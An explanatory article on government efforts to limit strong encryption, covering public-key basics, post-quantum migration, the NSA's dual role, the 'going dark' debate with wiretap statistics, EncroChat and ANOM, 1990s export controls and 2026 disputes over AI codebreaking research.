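# Government limits on strong encryption, from export controls and key escrow to AI codebreaking

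## Encryption, codebreaking and the government's two roles

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, means finding ways to read or forge encrypted or signed data without the key. Until the 1970s, both were mostly the work of armies, diplomats and spies. Then university researchers and companies began to publish strong encryption methods, and governments, especially the US government, looked for ways to limit them. Officials have reviewed research before publication, capped the strength of encryption in exported products, proposed to hold spare keys, secretly weakened standards and ordered companies to provide access. The dispute revived in 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography and the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked AI companies to pause that work.

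More depends on encryption now than in the 1970s. It protects bank logins, phone calls and home Wi-Fi. Paoletto (2026) points out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it also protects cars and city power grids.

### Opening a secure website

When a phone opens a bank's website, the only visible sign of cryptography is the small padlock mentioned in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026). Before the page loads, the phone and the bank's server have to agree on a key, and the phone has to check that the server really belongs to the bank.

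Public-key cryptography lets two machines agree on a key even though they share no secret and anyone on the network between them can watch what they send. In the method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, both sides start from two numbers that everybody may know, say 17 and 3. The phone picks a secret number, 6, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, which is 15. The server picks 7, does the same and sends 11. The phone then raises 11 to the power 6, the server raises 15 to the power 7, and after dividing by 17 both have a remainder of 8, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 17, 3, 15 and 11, but needs one of the secret powers to get 8, and so has to work out, for example, which power of 3 leaves 15. With numbers this small, that takes a minute of trial and error. To prevent this, real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long,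 or a related calculation on elliptic curves that works with shorter ones.

None of this proves to the phone who is at the other end, so the server also uses a digital signature. It computes a hash, a short string of characters, from the conversation so far. Ben-Sasson compares the hash to a fingerprint, one that changes completely if the smallest detail of the original changes. The server signs the hash with a private key that only the bank holds, and the phone checks the signature with the matching public key, which a company that the phone's software trusts has certified. In RSA, the best-known signature system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who could recover the two primes could sign as the bank. Phones check software updates in much the same way, so whoever holds a phone maker's signing key can sign updates that its phones will accept.

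From then on, the phone and the server use symmetric encryption, in which the same key scrambles and unscrambles the data. It is much faster than public-key encryption, and it protects the customer's data, including the password and the account balance.

### Key length, hard problems and real breaks

A codebreaker who has no faster method can try every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so governments that wanted to read messages encrypted with exported products cared a lot about key length. Cryptographers call the computation an attack needs its work factor and usually write it as a power of two. For example, finding a 128-bit key by trying every possibility takes up to 2^128 attempts.

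Public-key systems such as RSA need longer keys than symmetric systems for the same protection, because there are faster ways to find the two primes behind an RSA key than trying every possibility. A 3,072-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 128-bit symmetric key. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA keys in December 2026 as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to newer methods.

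Nobody has proved that factoring or finding the secret power in the phone's exchange is hard. Cryptographers believe both are hard because many capable people have tried for decades to find a fast method and, as far as the public record shows, have failed. Such a belief is called a hardness assumption, and nearly all public-key cryptography needs at least one. Some widely held beliefs about hardness have turned out to be false. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, mentions in a footnote that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any computer must take to solve certain logical puzzles.

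An encryption algorithm can have a mathematical weakness without being broken in practice. A weakness is any attack that needs less work than the designers believed, while a break is an attack that somebody can carry out on machines they can get, soon enough for the result to be useful. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, illustrates the difference with P versus NP, the open question of whether solving certain problems is much harder than checking their solutions. Even if the two turned out to be equally easy in theory, Knodel writes, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently anyone could actually solve the problems.

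The attack that CIRG assessed exposes a serious weakness in theory but is far from practical. It applies to a family of newer systems whose security grows with, among other things, a size called *n*. The attack's running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, far more slowly than cryptographers had thought it must. But the standards that use this mathematics keep *n* fixed at 256 and get their extra strength by adding more components, so the attack benefits little from this slower growth. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a large quantum computer, which nobody has. The smallest version of one of those standards is meant to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit symmetric key, so the older attacks, though also impractical, would take far fewer operations.

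CIRG does expect the attack to improve, though, which is why cryptographers take weaknesses seriously long before they become breaks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a case closer to a break, in which AI companies told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Encryption can also be broken without any flaw in the mathematics, because a short key can be found by trial and error.

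### Who holds the keys

The padlock covers data between the phone and the server, which then decrypts it. Bank customers want this, since the bank has to read a payment order to carry it out. With a messaging service, however, it lets the company read the messages, and a court can order the company to hand them over. With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the communicating users hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages or hand over their contents. Officials with a warrant may still learn from the company who wrote to whom, but to read the messages they need one of the phones or a change to the system.

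A modern phone encrypts its stored data under a key that depends on the owner's passcode and on a secret inside the phone's chip, so copying the data to another machine does not make it readable. Online backups are often weaker. If the backup company keeps a key, it can read the saved copy of a conversation that nobody could have read in transit. Much of the argument over Apple has been about locked phones and backups.

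An eavesdropper can also turn data in transit into stored data by recording the encrypted traffic and keeping it until an attack becomes available. Intelligence agencies and their critics call this "harvest now, decrypt later." The NSA and two other US agencies warned of it in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), and Matishak and Martin report that by December 2026 the NSA was writing that adversaries were already doing it. In the example above, the phone and server delete their secret numbers, 6 and 7, when the visit ends. A thief who steals the bank's signing key years later therefore cannot open the recording, but someone who learns to solve the underlying mathematical problem can. Signatures are less vulnerable to later attacks, because a forgery in 2035 does not undo a login that was genuine in 2026.

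### Post-quantum cryptography

Most plans to replace today's public-key methods are a response to quantum computing, a concern older than AI codebreaking. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could factor large numbers and find the secret exponents used in key exchange. Such a machine would break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and its elliptic-curve variants. It would weaken symmetric encryption much less, and longer keys would make up for most of the loss. No quantum computer of the required size exists, but the NSA treated the threat as one to prepare for when it published its first requirements for quantum-resistant systems (NSA, 2022).

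Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key methods that should withstand a quantum computer because they use different mathematics. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain points are very hard to find. The third builds signatures from hash functions alone. Ben-Sasson prefers hashes because they have less pattern for an AI to exploit, though he runs a company that builds on them. CIRG's less partisan advice is to keep moving to the new standards, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and build systems in which one method can be quickly swapped for another.

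New cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, which are the classified and military networks, according to an NSA estimate quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for those networks must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. Accounts of a June 2026 executive order differ on the deadline for other federal systems. Otto gives 2030 for the whole move, while Matishak and Martin give 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems of 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures.

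Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now in use. The companies described no immediate threat and said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The move to those standards, which engineers planned as protection against quantum computers, therefore also addresses these weaknesses.

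### One agency, two jobs

The NSA, which pressed hardest for that replacement, is also the main American codebreaking agency. In a flyer it describes itself as "home to America's codemakers and codebreakers". Its signals intelligence side collects and reads foreign communications for intelligence, counterintelligence and military operations. Its cybersecurity side protects national security information and the systems that carry it. In an earlier mission statement, the NSA defined this second job as keeping foreign adversaries away from sensitive or classified national security information, which does not obviously include a bank's website. The agency is also part of the military, and NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* lists support for troops in the field among its most important work.

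Britain has a similar arrangement. GCHQ intercepts foreign communications, and its National Cyber Security Centre advises the public on cyber defence. Germany assigns the two jobs to separate agencies, one for foreign intelligence and another, under the interior ministry, for information security.

The two jobs conflicted less when each country built its own cipher machines, because a flaw in a Soviet machine did not endanger an American one. Today a foreign ministry, a smuggling ring, an American bank and an American arms contractor may all use the same handshake as the phone above. Suppose the NSA finds a fast way to get from 15 and 11 to the shared 8 that also works for numbers of the size used in practice. If it keeps the method secret, it can read the foreign ministry's traffic, but the bank and the contractor stay exposed to any other country that makes the same discovery. If it publishes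 the method, everyone starts on repairs, including the foreign ministry, and the NSA loses that source of intelligence. The agency could fix its own government's systems before disclosing the flaw, but such a repair is hard to hide when the handshake is a public standard, and it would leave the bank exposed in the meantime.

Whether a government should disclose a weakness in encryption or keep it secret depends largely on a guess about how soon a rival will find it too. Secrecy does little harm if that will take decades, but a great deal if it will take months and repairs will take years.

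The government played both roles in the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which it adopted in 1977 for civilian use. IBM designed the cipher with advice from the NSA. The agency helped ensure that the cipher's inner tables resisted differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that academics published only around 1990. It also persuaded IBM that a shorter key, of 56 bits, was enough. DES was therefore unusually resistant to sophisticated attacks, but it was vulnerable to anyone who could afford to try every key. In the 1970s, very few organisations besides the NSA could.

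The events of late 2026 reflect the same two roles. On 2 December the agency publicly urged operators to replace vulnerable methods, a step that Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, described to Paoletto as "quite rare". Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, also reported that the NSA was considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant AI codebreaking result (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). A first look would help the agency equally whether it wanted to warn the public in good time or use the result before anyone else knew of it.

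### Timeline of the disputes

- **1977–1981, research review:** An NSA employee warned a professional society in 1977 that publishing cryptography papers could break export law, and in 1981 a study group recommended voluntary prepublication review, in which researchers send papers to the NSA before publishing them.
- **1993–2000, export rules and Clipper:** The White House proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993, with two federal agencies each holding part of every chip's key, and the government limited key lengths in exported products until it relaxed most of the rules in January 2000.
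- **2013, the Snowden disclosures:** In September three news organisations, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had secretly worked to weaken encryption standards and products.
- **2016 and 2025, the Apple cases:** A US court ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain after a reported government order for access.
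- **2026, AI codebreaking:** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Reuters's sources, and in December the agency was weighing security clearances and other restrictions for such work.

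## Why governments want to limit strong encryption

Governments have at least five reasons to limit encryption, and each favours a different kind of control. A detective, for example, wants to read one suspect's messages with a judge's permission and be able to show them to a jury. An intelligence agency wants to read foreigners' messages without their finding out. Officials often give several reasons at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the control they propose would work.

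### Five motives

The oldest motive is gathering foreign intelligence. The targets live abroad, where a domestic judge usually cannot order anyone to hand over a key, and they would change their systems if they suspected a leak. Intelligence agencies have therefore preferred measures that affect whole markets, such as export rules that keep strong products from foreign buyers, and hidden flaws in standards and equipment. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, notes that intelligence agencies and police have both complained about strong encryption for decades. But hidden flaws are a problem for police, who may have to explain in court where their evidence came from.

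Most suspects in criminal investigations use products from companies within a court's jurisdiction. Investigators want those companies to keep a way to decrypt customers' data and to use it when a judge orders them to.

Child protection investigations often begin without a suspect. In the United States, companies that find child sexual abuse material on their services report it to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to police. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026), the clearinghouse received 23,593 reports of financial sexual extortion in the first half of 2025, up from 13,842 a year earlier. A company that cannot read messages has much less to report. A spare key for use under warrant would not solve this, because police do not yet know whom to name in the warrant. Child protection is therefore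 an argument for checking everybody's messages, for example with client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks content before encrypting it.

Lawmakers can also make companies liable for abuse on their services. In July 2026 Senator Josh Hawley announced that the STOP CSAM Act, which would do this, was now part of the Senate's defence bill. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, Mullin (2026) warned that the act threatens everyone who uses encrypted messaging. A company that fears lawsuits over messages it cannot see may give up end-to-end encryption even if no law forbids it.

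No democratic government lists political surveillance among its reasons for limiting encryption, but past and recent cases give people reason to worry about it. The FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. in the 1960s with the attorney general's approval. In January 2026, according to Fox News, the FBI was investigating Signal group chats that activists in Minneapolis had allegedly used to track and impede immigration officers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the government also infiltrated group chats and obtained financial records of left-leaning organisations that it never accused of crimes. An agent can infiltrate a chat without breaking its encryption if somebody lets them in. A government that wants to map a political movement cares about contacts and membership at least as much as about messages, and it gains most from access that doesn't require a judge's approval.

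Agencies also want to protect their existing codebreaking methods, which lose much of their value once a researcher publishes them. This gives them a reason to favour controls on research, such as review before publication. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the rules the NSA was weighing in December 2026 would include limits on commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

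### The warrant that nobody can carry out

The argument the public hears most comes from the police. In 2015 the US deputy attorney general, Sally Yates, and the FBI's director, James Comey, told senators that they were losing the ability to obtain electronic evidence even with a court order or a warrant. In their *Statement Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, they explained that police often call this problem "going dark".

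The strongest argument for limiting encryption is that courts, rather than companies, should decide when police can read private messages. To search a home or tap a phone, police generally have to persuade a judge that they have good grounds, and the judge weighs those grounds against the suspect's privacy. With end-to-end encryption, the judge can still sign the warrant, but the company has no key and the suspect is unlikely to help. The company's engineering decision has then settled the matter in place of the court, regardless of how serious the crime is.

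European officials make the same case. Belga News Agency's *Europol chief calls on tech giants to unlock encrypted messages* summarises a January 2025 interview in which Catherine De Bolle, Europol's executive director, compared encryption to a locked door that police meet during a search. Europol called warrants for encrypted messages "unserviceable" in its threat assessment that year, according to TechRadar's *Europol doesn't only want an encryption backdoor, but also your metadata*. Graeme Biggar, head of Britain's National Crime Agency, acknowledged in 2024 that encryption protects people from many crimes. But ITPro's *Euro police chiefs rekindle end-to-end encryption battle amid continued rollouts* quotes him objecting to its "blunt and increasingly widespread rollout", which leaves companies less able to act on a warrant.

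None of these officials asks for a ban on encryption. The FBI supports "responsibly managed encryption". NTD's *FBI Issues Warning About Apple's iPhone Encryption* quotes the bureau's definition, under which the provider can decrypt the data and hand it over when served with a legal order. In December 2026, the bureau's cyber chief also urged companies to prepare for quantum-resistant encryption (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI cyber chief urges firms to prep for quantum-resistant encryption*). These positions are consistent as long as the provider keeps a key. Banks and most email services already work this way, and investigators ask why private messages should be different.

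An FBI section chief, Katie Noyes, told a UN internet forum in Riyadh that the bureau wanted encryption managed "much like in telecommunications", a remark that Tech Policy Press criticised. But phone companies are not an encouraging model. *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2025), the FBI director's testimony to the Senate, describes how a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into several of them. The group stole the call records of millions of customers, accessed the private communications of a smaller number and copied sensitive information related to law enforcement.

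De Bolle's comparison also omits the risk to other users. Police who break down a door damage one house, but a messaging company that must be able to open any conversation has to build that access into its whole system, and a thief who steals it can open every conversation too. CERT.at (2025), a post by Austria's computer security response team, accepts that police are frustrated and repeats the European Commission's figure that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. It still concludes that some of the Commission's proposals "run headlong into the core principles of the cyber security community".

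The FBI has recently pressed Congress less hard for a law on access to encrypted data, at least in its director's prepared testimony. In September 2025, the law that Director Kash Patel called urgent was about drones. *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026) lists encrypted chat applications among the places where domestic terrorists recruit and plan, but asks for money and about 3,200 more positions instead of a law on access. European bodies are more insistent. Europol's 2026 assessment tells police forces to advocate for stronger lawful access policies, and the European Commission has promised a roadmap of technical options as well as support for new decryption capacity at Europol after 2030. Britain has already issued an order to Apple, which the government has now had to confirm, according to Liberty's *Tell your MP*.

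### Counting failed wiretaps and locked phones

For years the FBI warned about "going dark" but could not say how often it happened. In September 2015 Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted that the bureau had "done a really bad job collecting empirical data", as The Intercept (2015) reported. Another senior official told *The Washington Post* anonymously that the government had not made its case, because it had no perfect example, such as a child's death or a terrorist attack.

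The best public figures come from the Wiretap Report, which the Administrative Office of the US Courts publishes every year. The table combines state and federal wiretaps. The 2015 figures come from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), and the 2020 figures come from the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The rest come from the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and its 2024 report.

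| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Officials could not decipher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 | 96% |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 | 88% |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 | 93% |

Critics of the FBI can no longer use wiretap figures to argue that its warnings about encryption are overblown. They had good reason to do so when the 2015 figures came out, because encryption had defeated 11 of 4,148 authorised wiretaps, or about one in 400. In 2025 it defeated 486 of 1,735, more than one in four. Prosecutors submitted no data on 329 of the 1,735, so the share among documented wiretaps was about a third.

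The true problem could be larger. Hess argued in 2015 that the report misleads because agents who expect a suspect to use encryption are "not going to pursue it" (The Intercept, 2015). This is plausible, since the average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963 and few supervisors would spend that on messages nobody can read. The 58% fall in authorised wiretaps between 2015 and 2025 is consistent with Hess's argument, but at least the latest drop has other explanations. The courts' report attributes part of it to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases the year before, and part to government shutdowns and changed priorities at Homeland Security. The counts also omit locked phones, stored data and warrantless foreign-intelligence interception by the NSA and others (The Intercept, 2016).

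A case can still succeed when officials cannot decipher a wiretap, because the suspect may also have made ordinary phone calls or an accomplice may have talked. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3% in 2025, to 5,633, although judges had authorised 24% fewer wiretaps. Nobody publishes the number of serious cases that collapsed because police could not decipher evidence, which is the figure needed to determine how much encryption hinders them.

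The FBI has overstated the number of devices it could not unlock. In January 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, blamed encryption for the bureau's failure to get into 7,775 locked devices. EFF's *Encryption and "Exceptional Access"* (2018) disputed this claim, arguing that police had many other lawful ways to get the evidence. In May the FBI admitted that the number was wrong. It had combined three separate databases with a faulty method, according to Worthy News' *FBI overstated number of locked cellphones in encryption debate*, which summarised a report in *USA Today*. *The Washington Post* put the real number at probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI promised a corrected figure but maintained that going dark "remains a serious problem", according to MacRumors' *FBI 'Grossly Inflated' Statistics on Investigations Stymied by Encrypted Smartphones* (2018). By July 2024 it had still not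 published the corrected figure, according to Techdirt, a persistent critic of the bureau.

A thousand locked phones would still leave gaps in a thousand investigations, but the episode made officials' numbers harder to trust. European governments have not offered much better evidence. In early 2025 the European Commission was still asking member states for examples of cases that encryption had disrupted, according to Computer Weekly's *Europol seeks evidence of encryption on crime enforcement*. British police cited a rape investigation in which the suspects had used WhatsApp. The article also describes an attacker who sent a document called "Jihad" to contacts on WhatsApp and iMessage minutes before the attack. That case is weaker evidence, because police could have read the document in time only if they were already monitoring the attacker's messages.

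### The "golden age of surveillance"

In 2011 the law professor Peter Swire and the researcher Kenesa Ahmad gave the best-known reply to the police argument, writing that investigators were living in a golden age for surveillance. Mobile phones reveal where their owners have been, records of calls and messages show who knows whom, and companies keep searchable files on what people buy and look up. In 1980, police would have needed a team of officers following a suspect for weeks to learn as much. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) also notes that technology has given investigators more digital material, and reports officials' complaint that encryption keeps some of it from them.

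How well metadata, the records about a message other than its content, can make up for unreadable messages depends on the service. An internal FBI guide from January 2021, later made public, listed what each messaging company could provide. With the right court order, WhatsApp could report the sender and recipient of a target's messages every 15 minutes, and the target's iCloud backup might contain the messages themselves. Signal could provide only the date and time a user registered and the date they last connected, so the suspects who take the most care leave the least metadata.

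Investigators can sometimes recover encrypted messages from the phone itself. In a case the security expert Schneier described in April 2026, they recovered Signal messages from an iPhone because it had stored the previews shown on its lock screen. Apple has since fixed this. Schneier also relayed a report that the FBI could not get into a *Washington Post* reporter's iPhone, which was in Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who expect sophisticated attacks.

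Investigators say that metadata can't always replace the content of messages, and that it may no longer exist when they need it. Metadata may prove that two people spoke 40 times in a week, but a prosecutor in a conspiracy case has to show what they agreed, and a detective looking for an abused child may need to see the pictures. Europol complains that data is often gone by the time investigators ask for it, and wants common rules on what companies keep and for how long. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that required phone and internet companies to keep everybody's metadata, and it has restricted such laws since. Several of the groups that tell police to use metadata also oppose laws that would make companies store it. Their position is consistent on privacy, but it leaves investigators with less metadata than their advice implies.

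Brian Townsend, a retired US drug enforcement agent, said in the NTD article that people already tolerate pervasive surveillance by companies they pay every month, yet resist access that is lawful and accountable. His complaint is fair, but it is also a reason to limit the companies' surveillance.

Swire and Ahmad were right that police can learn more about most people than ever before, but Yates and Comey were also right that a particular kind of evidence was disappearing. Location records may be more useful than any message in a murder investigation, while a case about grooming or a planned attack may depend mostly on what people wrote.

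### Hacking a suspect's device

A phone has to show its owner's messages in readable form, so police can target the device instead of the encryption. With a warrant, they use a flaw in the phone's software to install a program that copies messages as the suspect reads or types them, or to unlock the phone after seizing it. This leaves other people's encryption unchanged, and the work required for each target discourages mass use.

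The FBI used a broader version against Playpen, a child abuse website that hid its visitors' internet addresses. After seizing the site in 2015, agents kept it running for about two weeks and used it to send visitors' computers a program that reported their real addresses. The bureau later counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 55 American children identified or rescued. But a magistrate in Virginia had signed the warrant, and many courts ruled that it could not cover computers in other districts. Most of them admitted the evidence anyway because the agents had acted in good faith. A 2016 change to the federal rules allowed such warrants. In one Playpen case, a judge told prosecutors to show the defence how the hacking program worked, and they eventually dropped the charges to keep the program secret.

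That case points to a lasting conflict between defendants, who can reasonably ask whether the program did what police say, and police, who prefer to hide the flaw so they can reuse it. Hiding it leaves every other phone with the same flaw exposed, so police face the same choice as the NSA, on a smaller scale, between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. Agencies with a working tool are also strongly tempted to share it. In 2016, after getting into one attacker's iPhone, the FBI told local police that it would consider any tool that might help them, according to a letter quoted in Morris (2016), *FBI Will Help Local Police Unlock iPhones*.

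The public knows little about how often this happens. In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked Congress's audit office for a full review of how federal law enforcement agencies hack Americans' devices (Law360, *Dems Seek GAO Review Of Federal Agencies Hacking Americans*).

### EncroChat and ANOM

Police can also attack a whole service if they believe most of its customers are criminals. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 people. French police found its servers in the northern city of Roubaix and used them in spring 2020 to send malware to the phones. The malware copied the messages stored on each phone and collected new ones until June, when the company noticed and told customers to throw their phones away. According to a Council of the EU document, the operation led to more than 6,500 arrests and the seizure of close to €900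 million in assets.

France treated the method used to hack EncroChat phones as a military secret, so defence lawyers in other countries could not examine how police had obtained the messages. British law bars prosecutors from using most intercepted communications as evidence, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal allowed the messages only because it held that the hacking software had taken them from the phones' storage and not in transit. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that German prosecutors could request EncroChat data that France already held. It added that a court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot effectively comment on it and it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict. Defendants also objected that police had copied messages from phones across the network without first suspecting each owner of a crime.

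The FBI went further with ANOM and ran the service itself. An informant who was developing a new encrypted phone for criminals offered it to the bureau, which secretly had a copy of every message sent to a server where police could read it. By June 2021, when police revealed the operation, criminals had bought about 12,000 ANOM phones and sent 27 million messages on them. Police in 16 countries made more than 800 arrests. The CIA had earlier done something similar to foreign governments through Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

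Because the US constitution restricts searches, the FBI arranged not to read messages from phones in the United States. Another country, whose name the FBI kept secret, supplied the other messages after its own courts had approved the collection. Defence lawyers argued that this arrangement let the FBI avoid American judges. In Australia, where police had helped to run ANOM, defendants argued that the collection was illegal interception. Parliament passed a law in 2025 to confirm that it was not.

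Both operations relied on customers who had paid for a special phone. Police cannot easily repeat them on WhatsApp or Signal, where a malicious update would reach huge numbers of innocent people. Europol finds that a growing number of group chats devoted to child abuse use ordinary encrypted apps. Many of these groups vet new members, and some switch apps if they suspect theirs of cooperating with the authorities. The most careful offenders would probably leave any app that had to give police access. Others might stay because, according to Europol, ordinary apps also attract offenders who have neither the skill nor the will to use the dark web.

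## Export controls that capped key length

In the early 1990s, anyone in the United States could make, sell or use encryption software of any strength, but sending it abroad without permission broke the law that governs exports of tanks and missiles. The controls were mainly meant to protect American intelligence gathering abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so officials could influence what foreigners used by deciding what those companies exported. They limited most ordinary software for export to 40-bit keys.

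### A licence to export software

The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, reports that exporters at the time had to apply for a licence to ship a product to a particular foreign buyer for stated uses, and their sales contract had to hold the buyer to those uses. The NSA judged the risk to intelligence gathering. Officials could take as long as they liked, no court could review a refusal, and the reasons for it might be classified. Even companies that made encryption only for American customers had to register with the department.

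According to the NSA, a decision on an export application usually took a few weeks. Companies replied that this estimate left out the much longer negotiations before they applied, in which they learned what they would have to change. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had called approval a formality. Until February 1996, an American who took a laptop with encryption software on a business trip abroad needed a temporary export licence.

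Companies much preferred to have their products on the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). There, the government reviewed a product only once, had to decide within 120 days and could refuse only on specific grounds. In 1992 a trade group, the Software Publishers Association, agreed with the government on a quick way to get some mass-market software onto this list. The software had to use RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. If it used public-key cryptography to deliver that key, the large number at the centre of the calculation (in RSA, the product of the two primes) could have at most 512 bits. The software also had to prevent users from changing any of this. To check a product, the State Department sent its maker a random key and some test data, and compared the encrypted result with the correct answer.

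The National Research Council committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could get stronger encryption products for financial transactions, and American-controlled companies abroad could usually get them for internal use. But one multinational company's office in China did not easily qualify, because a Chinese company owned it. Intruders later copied computer files there that encryption might have protected.

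The State Department could also refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to codebreaking. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss company got the contract.

### Weaker products at home

American software companies made about half their sales abroad, so they had good reason to sell a single version everywhere. Writing a second version with a longer key was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting both versions, and keeping them compatible, cost much more.

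Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered two versions. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, supported 128-bit keys. The downloadable version was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could get it, and most American users had it too because downloading was so much easier. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.

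Nobody was sure what counted as an export on the internet. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that an American site could offer encryption software if it put the files in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, next to a notice that they were for Americans and Canadians only. Officials also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but were built so that customers could add it. Companies sometimes left encryption out altogether to avoid the rules.

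The rules also weakened security features they were not meant to cover. Kerberos, a system for proving a user's identity to computers on a network, contained a small amount of code for keeping data secret. To be safe, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part the identity check needed. Products that only checked identity were in principle exempt, but many companies did not know about the exemption or did not trust it.

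The FBI told the National Research Council committee that export controls had quite possibly held back encryption sales to Americans too, a side effect that benefited the bureau.

### How long it takes to try every key

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. A 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has 16 more bits, which multiplies the work by 2^16, or 65,536, so the same machine would need about 2.3 years. For a 128-bit key, it would need about 10^22 years.

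On average, a searcher finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. Two machines take half as long as one because each can search a different part of the range. How long a short key lasts therefore depends mostly on how much the attacker can spend.

In 1995, ordinary computers tested far fewer than a billion keys a second, but 40-bit keys were already too short to be secure. That summer Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to find the 40-bit key protecting a test order to Netscape's online shop in eight days. In January 1996 an MIT student did the same, also in eight days, with one $83,000 graphics computer.

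That month seven cryptographers and computer scientists published *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), which estimated how long attackers with better equipment would take to find a key. The estimates covered both off-the-shelf programmable chips and chips designed to search for keys. The table gives the average times.

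| Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

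"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. For data that had to stay secret for 20 years, it recommended at least 90 bits. The increase included about 14 bits to allow for faster computers, assuming that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. The paper saw no economic reason to use short keys, because longer ones added little to the cost of encryption.

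The Business Software Alliance, whose members wanted looser export rules, supported the one-day meeting behind the report. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), a newsletter item, says the Alliance hired the authors. A few months later the National Research Council committee drew a milder conclusion. It called 56-bit DES "good enough" for most purposes, probably for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organisations could sustain such attacks. It recommended making DES products easy to export, as long as their makers gave the government full technical details in confidence.

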